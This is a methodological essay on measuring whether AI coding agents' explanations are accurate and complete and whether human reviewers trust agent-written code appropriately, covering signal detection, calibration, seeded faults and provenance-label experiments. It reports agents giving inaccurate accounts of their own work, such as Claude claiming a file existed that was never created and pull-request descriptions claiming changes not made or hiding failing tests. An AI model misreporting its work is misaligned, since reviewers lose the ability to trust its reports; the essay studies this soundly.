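Small error rates for single claims add up over a whole explanation. If each factual claim has a 94.3% chance of being true and errors are independent, a description with five claims has a 25% chance of containing at least one false one. Leith found about that rate in practice: leaving proposed fixes aside, 21.6% to 23.0% of replies contained an error, depending on which model judged them. An evaluator should therefore report both the share of claims that are true and the share of explanations with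 any false claim.

Some of the errors would be hard to spot without the log. Claude told the user that certain functions ran "millions of times", although it had counted their calls 33 seconds earlier and the highest count was 296,681. In another case, the user couldn't find a file, and Claude said it was in Claude's separate workspace. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed.

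A human researcher checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of statement. That agreement is high enough for language models to do the first pass, with people checking a sample. The error rates come from one project and from chat replies instead of pull request descriptions. A user can question a chat reply immediately, but a reviewer may read a description hours after the agent has stopped work. The study also covered only what Claude stated, so it does not measure how often Claude left out something important.

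### Looking for omissions

A completeness test has to start from the code. A programmer who has not read the explanation inspects the change and the log, and lists everything a reviewer should know before approving. The list might include behaviour that nobody requested, failing or skipped tests, unfinished parts and new packages. A second programmer then marks which items the explanation mentions.

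For the reminder change, the first programmer might list two things: that three tests fail, and that the program also emails customers who are disputing an invoice. The description mentions neither, so it scores zero out of two on completeness, even though three of its five claims are true. In Tom's case, the missing item was the new behaviour of the address function.

The list should contain only things that could change a careful reviewer's decision. If it contains every edit, the longest explanation will score highest. The programmers should also agree on what counts as serious before they see any explanations, since it is easy to excuse an omission after reading a confident summary.

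### Descriptions on public projects

Most research on agents' descriptions has used public repositories. Before agents submitted whole changes, developers could use GitHub Copilot to help describe changes they had made themselves. In *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024), Xiao, Hata and colleagues studied 18,256 pull requests with descriptions partly written by Copilot, and found that they spent less time in review and were more likely to be merged. But developers chose when to use the feature, so these changes may have been easier to review anyway.

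The same problem affects newer work on agents. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents, counting features of each description, including its length, headings, lists, code samples, emojis and polite phrases. Codex used headings and lists most, and had the highest merge rate (82.6%) and the shortest median time to a final decision. Copilot had the lowest merge rate (43.0%) and the longest median time (13 hours). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that structured descriptions are associated with faster reviews.

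That conclusion comes from comparing agents that differ in much more than their use of headings. Codex also made smaller changes and split them into fewer commits. Its median time to a decision was 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, which again suggests that many developers decide on Codex's changes before the pull request exists. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and drew the largest share of negative comments, but had the second-highest merge rate. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association. They also measured only the form of the descriptions, so a description with clear headings would count as well structured even if its claims were false.

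Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that did not match the code. They gave each of 23,247 pull requests a similarity score:

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type term checks whether the agent edited the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type term checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as serious mismatches.

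The true share is probably higher. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, the score had caught only 54.8% of the serious mismatches, and 74.2% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, there would be 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550, mismatches (2.4%). This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The score also doesn't measure what the code does, so the false statement that misled Tom might not have lowered it.

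The annotators then sorted 432 partly or seriously mismatched descriptions by their main problem. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text. The last two groups are mainly incomplete rather than inaccurate, so checking only whether the claims are true would miss many bad descriptions.

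Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Gong and colleagues connect this gap with reviewers' trust, but much of it comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. For the other four agents, the acceptance rates work out at about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. Some of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been abandoned drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", and a project would close an empty change regardless of its description. Still, mismatched pull requests were more likely to be rejected in a regression that accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

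Mismatched pull requests also took longer to merge, an average of 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. The difference of about 40 hours per pull request is review latency, not active review time, although Gong and colleagues describe it as waste and speak of thousands of hours of lost review effort. The mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews on average (0.42 compared with 0.74) and fewer comments.

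*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds a more favourable result, with agents' descriptions consistently very similar in meaning to their code changes. The two results are compatible, since most descriptions are about the right subject. But similarity is a weak test of truth. A reviewer needs to know whether "all tests pass" or "all tests but three pass" is true, and those sentences are nearly the same.

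### Randomly assigning explanations to reviewers

An accurate, complete explanation can still fail to improve a reviewer's decision. To test whether explanations help, an evaluator needs an experiment with code changes whose quality is already known, half sound and half faulty. For each change, the evaluator prepares an accurate explanation and a misleading one of similar length and format. Reviewers then see the change with the accurate explanation, the misleading one or none, chosen at random.

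For a faulty change, the accurate explanation should describe what the code does without calling it a fault, because an agent that had recognised the fault would presumably have fixed it. For the billing change, it would say that the address function returns a blank for any postcode it cannot read, and the reviewer would still have to realise that this is a problem. The misleading explanation would say that only invoices with a missing postcode are affected. Sound changes also need misleading explanations, such as one that describes a side effect the code does not have, to test whether a bad explanation makes reviewers reject good code.

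The evaluator records each decision, the active review time and, for each rejection, the fault the reviewer names. Results without an explanation are the baseline for measuring the most that an accurate explanation can help and how much damage a misleading one can do. To compare particular agents, the evaluator should add, for each one, a group of reviewers who see its unedited explanation, which may fall anywhere between accurate and misleading.

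A reviewer who discovers one misleading explanation may distrust all the later ones. In experiments on AI advice, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022) did not tell participants during the main phase whether their answers were right, so that their view of the AI would stay stable. A code review study can also withhold feedback, then tell reviewers about the misleading explanations at the end. Reviewers may still notice them on their own, so the evaluator should randomise the order of the changes and check whether later decisions differ from earlier ones. The study should use a private copy of the repository so that nobody can merge a faulty change by accident.

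The experiment needs many reviews. Suppose 24 reviewers each judge six sound changes and six faulty ones, with two of each kind in each of three explanation conditions. That gives 288 reviews, or 48 for each combination of explanation and code quality. If reviewers approve about half of the faulty changes, the 95% interval for the difference between two explanations is about ±20 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±10 would take 96 reviewers, and somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same person or about the same change are not independent.

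### Why a satisfaction rating is not enough

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it, and they may experience this as help. Asking reviewers whether an explanation helped them could therefore give misleading results, though it would take much less work than testing their judgment.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review or a short argument for the answer. Explanations often improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On the beer reviews,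 accuracy was 89% with confidence scores alone and 88% when the AI's main evidence was also highlighted.

Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a human expert rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. None of these explanations significantly improved accuracy, but an evaluator who relied on the ratings would have recommended them.

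The book reviews were a partial exception, since highlighting the AI's main evidence there improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task themselves and learned to rely on it less.

The mix of sound and faulty changes can also make an unhelpful explanation look good. Suppose an explanation raises reviewers' approval of sound changes from 70% to 85%, and of faulty ones from 30% to 45%. With 40 changes of each kind, reviewers make 56 correct decisions with or without the explanation. But with 80 sound changes and 20 faulty ones, correct decisions rise from 70 to 79, although reviewers now approve nine faulty changes instead of six. The explanation has made reviewers approve more changes without helping them tell good code from bad, and approving more produces more correct decisions when most changes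 are sound. Bansal and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies in which the AI was much more accurate than the people, and they chose their examples so that the two were about equal. An evaluator should report results for sound and faulty changes separately.

People's confidence in their own checking is not a good substitute either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task for which they had used AI-written code. Just over half said they had run the code, and about 3% mentioned automated tests. Their confidence in their evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they reported, but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Some surely did more checks than they reported. Even so, a reviewer who feels well informed by an explanation may feel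 that way because they trusted the agent from the start.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to follow a logical argument about a passage might as well answer the question themselves, or accept the AI's answer without checking it. If an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task, people should catch more of the AI's mistakes.

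The researchers tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. An AI suggested one exit and was correct 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could check it by following the line. On the largest mazes, the highlighted route made participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions. It made no difference on the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted it would help on the medium ones. In further studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers.

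Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, agree that an explanation has to help people check the answer, but they doubt that it often can. They collected 29 results from experiments on AI advice and asked whether people with explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only five results showed a clear benefit from the explanations, and those were the only five in which the explanation let people verify the answer. One of the five was the maze research. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Both also co-authored the study by Bansal and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

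Vasconcelos and colleagues and Fok and Weld disagree about how many tasks resemble a maze with a highlighted route, where the explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to explanations that are too hard to check, which better design could fix. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no explanation would make the answer easy to verify. For example, a judge cannot confirm a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, whichever factors the AI highlights.

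Agents make both kinds of claim in code review. If the agent writes that it has fixed a crash and gives the command that used to cause it, the reviewer can run that command on the old and new code in a minute or two. The claim that a change affects only invoices with a missing postcode is much harder to confirm, because the reviewer has to consider every place where the program uses the address function. The agent can't prove this claim with a short demonstration, although a single counterexample would refute it. Fok and Weld give an example with the same difficulty, in which an AI has to name the nearest of three exits from a maze. Highlighting the route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away.

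An evaluator can test which kind matters more by adding a condition in which every claim in the explanation comes with a line reference or a command to run. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, this should help most with large changes, where reading everything takes a lot of effort. If Fok and Weld are right, it should help with faults that a command can expose and do little for faults in code that the explanation never mentions, so the experiment needs both types of fault. It might even lead reviewers to miss more of the unmentioned faults, because a reviewer who has watched the agent's commands succeed could easily feel that the review is finished, although the agent chose which commands to supply.

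## Calculating whether trust matches reliability

The rate at which developers accept an agent's code can't show whether they trust the agent too much, because it leaves out whether the accepted code was sound. A high rate could go with a good assistant or a bad one. It is still usually the figure available when somebody asks about excessive trust, since companies that sell coding assistants can easily count it. Baltes and colleagues point out that even if acceptance did measure trust, it would not measure whether that trust is calibrated.

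An approval may not reflect the developer's opinion of the agent. Baltes and colleagues warn of "trust laundering", in which developers with little trust in AI-written code accept it anyway because they expect the tests and later checks to catch any problem. An evaluator therefore has to compare each approval with the quality of the change, as established beforehand by a panel or another standard.

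### Two reviewers, 200 changes

Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 200 changes from an agent, of which 160 are sound and 40 are faulty. Each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (160) | Correct approval: A 152, B 136 | Under-reliance: A 8, B 24 |
| Faulty (40) | Over-reliance: A 16, B 8 | Correct rejection: A 24, B 32 |

An approval rate close to the agent's reliability doesn't show that a reviewer catches faults. The agent's reliability is 80%. A approved 168 changes (84%), which is close to that figure, while B approved 144 (72%) and looks too distrustful. But A let through 40% of the faulty changes and B only 20%. Somebody who approved 80% of the changes at random would match the agent's reliability exactly and let through 80% of the faults.

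For each reviewer, the evaluator should report the share of faulty changes approved (40% for A and 20% for B) and the share of sound changes rejected (5% for A and 15% for B). The share of merged changes that are faulty is a different figure, which is 10% for A (16 of 168 approvals) and 6% for B. A project may care more about that figure, but it would fall if the agent improved, even if the reviewers did not.

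Reviewers can also repair a change instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of reliance mostly use tasks with a single label or a true-or-false answer, which people can simply accept or reject. For code, a workable rule is to treat a repair as a rejection of the submitted version, and to count any rejection of a faulty change as correct only if the reviewer found the real fault. Rejecting the faulty billing change over a variable name, for example, would not count as correct.

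### Discrimination and threshold

B caught more faults than A but also rejected three times as many sound changes, so B could be better at recognising faults or merely stricter. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that the reviewer sees some evidence of a fault in every change and rejects any change whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty changes show more evidence on average, but some sound changes show more than some faulty ones. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound changes, in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured upward from the midpoint between those averages.

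If *H* is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects and *F* is the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects, the formulas are as follows. (*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when language models decide to act.)

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For A, *d′* is 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90. For B, it is 0.842 + 1.036 = 1.88. The thresholds are 0.70 for A and 0.10 for B. B is therefore stricter but no better at telling good code from bad. A could get much the same results as B by rejecting on weaker evidence.

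Neither threshold is right in itself. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the best threshold as the one that maximises the expected payoff, which under the same assumptions gives

best *c* = ln[(sound share × cost of rejecting a sound change) / (faulty share × cost of an escaped fault)] / *d′*

When there are four sound changes for every faulty one, A's threshold is about right if the two mistakes are equally serious, and B's if an escaped fault is a little over three times as serious as the other mistake.

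The formulas also help interpret experiments on explanations. In an earlier example, an explanation raised approval of sound changes from 70% to 85% and of faulty ones from 30% to 45%. This raises *d′* only from 1.05 to 1.16 but *c* from 0 to 0.46, so the explanation mainly makes reviewers require more evidence before they reject a change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that oversee other AI systems. A long record of an AI's steps might make its errors harder to catch, which would lower *d′*, or make the overseer more inclined to reject everything, which would lower *c*.

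Two decimal places overstate the precision of these estimates. With 200 changes, the 95% interval for each reviewer's *d′* is about ±0.5, so A and B could differ by as much as 0.7 in either direction. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how an AI model judges earthquake-style building damage, treats two values of *d′* within 0.10 of each other as unchanged. Distinguishing two human reviewers that finely would take roughly ten thousand judgements from each.

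The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally among sound and faulty changes. As a check, *FearCaut-Qwen* also reports *A′*, an index that does not need this assumption and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.89, but the sample is too small to confirm that B discriminates better.

A reviewer who catches every fault causes a different problem, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total in such cases. This correction changes 40 faults caught out of 40 to 40.5 / 41, with a *z* of 2.25, and 5 out of 5 to 5.5 / 6, with a *z* of 1.38. Evaluators should therefore compare reviewers who have seen similar numbers of faulty changes.

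### Stated confidence

An approval doesn't record how confident the reviewer was. To measure that confidence, the evaluator can ask after each decision how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that the change does what it should. This question works better than a general rating of the agent, because a point on a survey scale doesn't correspond to any particular share of working code. For example, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot and again after a ten-day project. The students' trust rose on average, but their ratings can't be used to determine whether the rise was justified.

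Stated probabilities can be compared with outcomes directly. For a calibration curve, the evaluator groups changes by stated probability and plots the share of each group that was sound. Of 20 changes that a reviewer put at 90%, about 18 should be sound. The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a sound change and 0 for a faulty one, so lower is better. Three more invented reviewers judge the same 200 changes:

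| Reviewer | Stated probability | Share that was sound | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% for all 200 | 80% | 0.16 |
| D | 95% for 140, 45% for 60 | 95% and 45% | 0.11 |
| E | 99% for 140, 70% for 60 | 95% and 45% | 0.13 |

C and D are both perfectly calibrated, but only D can sort the changes. E sorts them as well as D does but is overconfident, especially about the doubtful ones. The Brier score splits into parts that show this:

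Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + *q*(1 − *q*)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its actual share of sound changes. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's actual share and the overall share, *q*. For E, the sum is 0.02 − 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.13. D has the same resolution as E but no miscalibration, and both are zero for C.

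Stated confidence suits studies with a few hundred judgements and a verdict on every change. With fewer judgements, the curve is mostly noise, because a group of 20 changes that are 80% sound has an interval of about ±18 points. Brier scores for different agents are not directly comparable, because they depend on how many of each agent's changes are sound. If 98% of an agent's changes are sound, a reviewer who answers "98%" every time without reading scores 0.02, far better than D.

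### A signed gap between trust and trustworthiness

An even simpler measure is average trust minus actual reliability. E's stated probabilities average 90%, so the gap is +10 points, which indicates over-trust. The gap can show whether a reviewer trusts too much or too little on average, but not whether they can pick out the bad changes, since it is zero for both C and D.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed that recalculates such a gap throughout a conversation with a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. The system estimated each person's trust from their ratings and whether they accepted the answers, then subtracted an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. It classed the person as well calibrated if the gap was within a tolerance of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task.

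All fifteen sessions began in "under-trust", before anyone had used the chatbot. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The trust estimate averaged 0.658 and came from questionnaire answers on a scale of 1 to 7, rescaled to 0 to 1. A participant would have needed an average answer above 6 to count as well calibrated. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their system imposed this state. A team would make the same mistake if it subtracted an agent's pass rate from its developers' average survey score.

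The later readings are hard to interpret too, because researchers assigned the changes in trustworthiness by hand. Ding and colleagues also conclude that a single difference doesn't show whether the gap opened because trust rose or because quality fell. Subtraction makes sense when both numbers are probabilities of the same event, such as the stated chance that a change is sound and the share of changes that were sound. Subtraction is then a reasonable way to track a team's average over time.

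### Measures that need a first judgement

A reviewer who approves a sound change may have relied on the AI or may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by having people decide first, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differed:

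relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose Tom judges 100 changes and then sees an AI reviewer's verdicts, which differ from his on 40 of them. The AI is right about 25 of the 40, and Tom switches on 15 of those, so his relative AI reliance is 60%. Tom was right about the other 15 and keeps his verdict on 12, so his relative self-reliance is 80%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines a switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Tom's is 18 / 40, or 45%, which counts his 15 correct switches and 3 incorrect ones alike.

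Schemmer and colleagues' measures work for an AI reviewer, which can recommend approval or rejection, but work poorly for a coding agent, which in effect recommends approval whenever it submits a change. If Tom would have approved a faulty change anyway, the measures exclude the case because he and the agent agree, even though the fault gets through review. The two-by-two table works better for the agent's own changes.

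Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and another ten used the older one, which compares only the final decision with the advice. In 20 of the experiments people decided in two or more steps, and in 20 the participants were novices. Asking people to decide before they see the advice may also change what the study measures. Raees and Papangelis found that few techniques improved reliance, and those few included techniques that force people to think before they accept advice. A reviewer in a two-step study may therefore be more careful than the same reviewer in everyday work.

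Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when, and only when, it is right. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separately measuring how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it and whether they follow it in the right cases.

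Tom got 27 of his 40 disagreements right. If the code contained enough information to settle all of them, an ideal reviewer would have followed the AI 25 times and got all 40 right. An ideal reviewer limited to Tom's 18 switches would have got 33 right. Tom therefore lost seven correct decisions by following the AI too rarely and six by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues do the calculation in payoffs instead of counts, so that confusing two nearly equal options counts as a smaller loss than ignoring an obviously better one. The difficult step is estimating how well an ideal reviewer could do with the available information, which is usually not enough to get every decision right. Benk and Sokol add that the framework works only once the decision problem is defined, with known outcomes and values. It therefore suits factual questions about code better than questions about what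 the people running a project want.

### When faults are rare

In the invented study, 20% of changes were faulty. If only 2% were, the share of correct decisions would be almost useless as a measure. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. At the rates in the table, B would be right only 85% of the time, despite catching 16 of the 20 faulty changes in every 1,000. Of B's 163 rejections, 147 would be of sound changes.

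Rare faults also make miss rates expensive to estimate. For a miss rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, the number of faulty changes required for a 95% interval is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Estimating a 40% miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 faulty changes. If 2% of natural changes are faulty, reviewers would have to read about 4,600 of them. At 22 minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours, and a panel would also have to judge all 4,600 to find out which were faulty. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many changes.

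Seeding faults avoids most of this work. A programmer takes a change that the panel has judged sound and introduces one realistic fault, preferably modelled on a mistake the agent has made before. To prove that the fault is real, the programmer writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version. This test is kept hidden from reviewers. The project's ordinary tests should still pass, or reviewers could find the fault by glancing at the test results. The evaluator can then choose what share of the changes are faulty.

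| Share of changes that are faulty | Reviews needed for 92 faults | Time at 22 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,600 | 1,687 hours |
| 10% | 920 | 337 hours |
| 20% | 460 | 169 hours |
| 50% | 184 | 67 hours |

Making half the changes in a study faulty is the cheapest design but also the least realistic, because people look harder when there is more to find. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Reading code differs from scanning an X-ray, and reviewers can run the program, so the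 effect may not be the same size in code review, but it probably runs in the same direction. If so, the study would make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work.

Any seeding rate high enough to save much work may also affect reviewers' alertness. In an experiment with several targets, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that performance improved gradually as targets became more common. People's expectations also matter, and according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, their effect depends on whether people formed them from experience or received them as an instruction. An evaluator should give every reviewer the same information about the study and avoid announcing the rate.

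How far a study with many faults can be trusted depends on why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the threshold. If this shift is the only cause, *d′* from the study should still hold at work, but the miss rate will not. For example, if A's threshold rose from 0.70 to 1.20 when faults became rare and *d′* stayed at 1.9, A's miss rate would rise from 40% to 60%. But people may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, which *Self-Generated Expectations* mentions as another cause. A reviewer who stops halfway through a change has no evidence about the rest, so *d′* would fall too. Running the study at two fault rates, such as 5% and 20%, and timing the reviews would help to distinguish these explanations.

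Seeding faults measures inattention but may do little to reduce it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials, the screening equivalent of seeded faults, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Individual differences* describes seven attempted remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they had lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

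Seeded faults can also differ from natural ones in difficulty. A reversed comparison in one line is easier to spot than a requirement the agent never implemented. Ding and colleagues had a related problem with their chatbot. To control when quality dropped, they had to use tasks simple enough that its answers were otherwise adequate, which removed the natural variation they would have needed to tell whose judgement was at fault. A code study should therefore include some of the agent's own known faults and report miss rates separately for seeded and natural faults.

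### Wrong labels and repeated judgements

All of these calculations treat the standard as correct. Errors in it distort the results most when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and a panel finds all 20 but also mislabels 2% of the 980 sound changes. It labels about 40 changes faulty, half of which are sound. A perfect reviewer would approve those sound changes and appear to miss 50% of faults. If 40 of 200 changes were faulty, the same error rate would add only about three false labels, and a perfect reviewer would appear to miss 7% of faults.

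Labels can be wrong, as when eight of the Django changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment were at first wrongly labelled faulty. This is less likely for seeded faults with a hidden test, provided that somebody has checked the test against the bug report. Two panel members should independently label each natural change, and the evaluator should calculate the results with and without disputed changes. Only leaving them out would make the reviewers look better, since disputed changes are likely to be the hard ones.

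The standard can also drift. Benk and Sokol note that calibration requires a stable reference point, but an AI system may change its users' preferences. Maintainers who have merged verbose agent-written code for a year may come to see it as normal. If the panel's taste has shifted in the same way, reviewers will seem better calibrated without having become more careful. Having the panel relabel a few old changes each year would reveal the shift.

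Finally, a hundred judgements from ten people contain less information than a hundred from a hundred people, because each reviewer's decisions resemble one another. If *m* is the number of judgements per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With ten seeded faults per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The hundred judgements are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the margin on a 40% miss rate widens from 10 points to 13. Showing everybody the same few faults has a similar effect, since the result depends on how hard those faults are to find.

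Each reviewer still needs to judge many changes, because two or three decisions are too few to estimate a threshold. The evaluator should calculate *d′* for each reviewer and then average, because pooling the decisions first biases the result. A and B together rejected 56 of 80 faulty changes and 32 of 320 sound ones, which gives a pooled *d′* of 1.81, lower than either reviewer's own. Showing reviewers some changes a second time, as with the panel, tests their consistency. A reviewer who reverses a fifth of those verdicts is partly guessing. Reversing none doesn't prove consistency, because the reviewer may remember the code.

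## What makes reviewers trust AI-written code too much or too little

Reviewers A and B differed mainly in how much evidence of a fault they required before rejecting a change. Many things besides the code can affect that, such as a notice that an AI wrote the change, reassuringly tidy comments, or the memory of fifty earlier changes that turned out fine. Researchers have studied some of these influences by recording what people do and others by asking them. Developers say they are much stricter with AI-written code, but experiments that label code as AI-written often find little or no difference.

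### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

A provenance label tells the reviewer whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Researchers can isolate its effect by randomly assigning different labels to the same code. This effect matters to projects that require contributors to disclose AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories had a policy on AI contributions, and 51% of those policies required disclosure.

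Huang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2020, before modern coding agents existed. They showed 37 students pull requests that appeared to come from a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded the students' eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted pull requests attributed to the machine less often. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, describes the difference as small and notes that the supposed machine author was an automated repair tool.

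Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 28 students who checked and repaired code written by a language model, with or without knowing where it came from. Those who knew searched and checked more, and they repaired the code better. Jarmak considers this strong evidence for disclosure, but notes that participants' mental workload also rose and that the code fragments were short. She adds that any benefit from a label depends on what people do after reading it.

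A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of edits and accept or reject a proposed revision included in it. Participants saw either a correct or an incorrect revision, in simple or complex code, with a label naming a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted correct or incorrect revisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

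Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four short pieces of code in late 2025. The page showed the code with its author's rank and a sentence saying either that the author had used AI assistance or that no AI was involved. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to +0.06) and had no detectable effect on ratings of the code. Reviewers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations higher, and its author 0.18 higher, when the author was presented as a principal engineer instead of a junior one.

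This result conflicts with an earlier finding that Butler and colleagues set out to test. Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations.

| Experiment | Supposed author | What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Automated repair tool | Acceptance | Slightly lower |
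| Tang and colleagues | Language model | Checking and repair | More checking, better repair, higher workload |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineer using AI | Rated competence | 9% lower |
| Singh and colleagues | AI | Acceptance of correct and incorrect revisions | None supported |
| Butler and colleagues | Engineer using AI | Ratings of code and author | None detected |

### Why the label experiments disagree

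Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Tang's participants had to repair the code, so the extra searching prompted by the label could improve their work. Singh's participants only had to accept or reject a revision. A label could make them read a revision twice without changing their decision, and the experiment would record no effect.

The studies also differed in how many reviewers used AI. In Gai's study, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. They rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.02 for adopters. Only 41% of the engineers in that study were adopters, whereas 97.8% of Butler's participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. If each group at Microsoft applied the same penalty as in Gai's study, the average would be about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for Butler's experiment to detect.

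Butler and colleagues therefore suggest that the penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on disclosing AI use, covering work from analytics to creative writing. They expect the penalty to persist because it shrank but did not disappear among people who liked technology. Neither view follows directly from the data. People who dislike AI-written code may avoid AI tools for that reason, and they might still dislike it if their employer made them use one.

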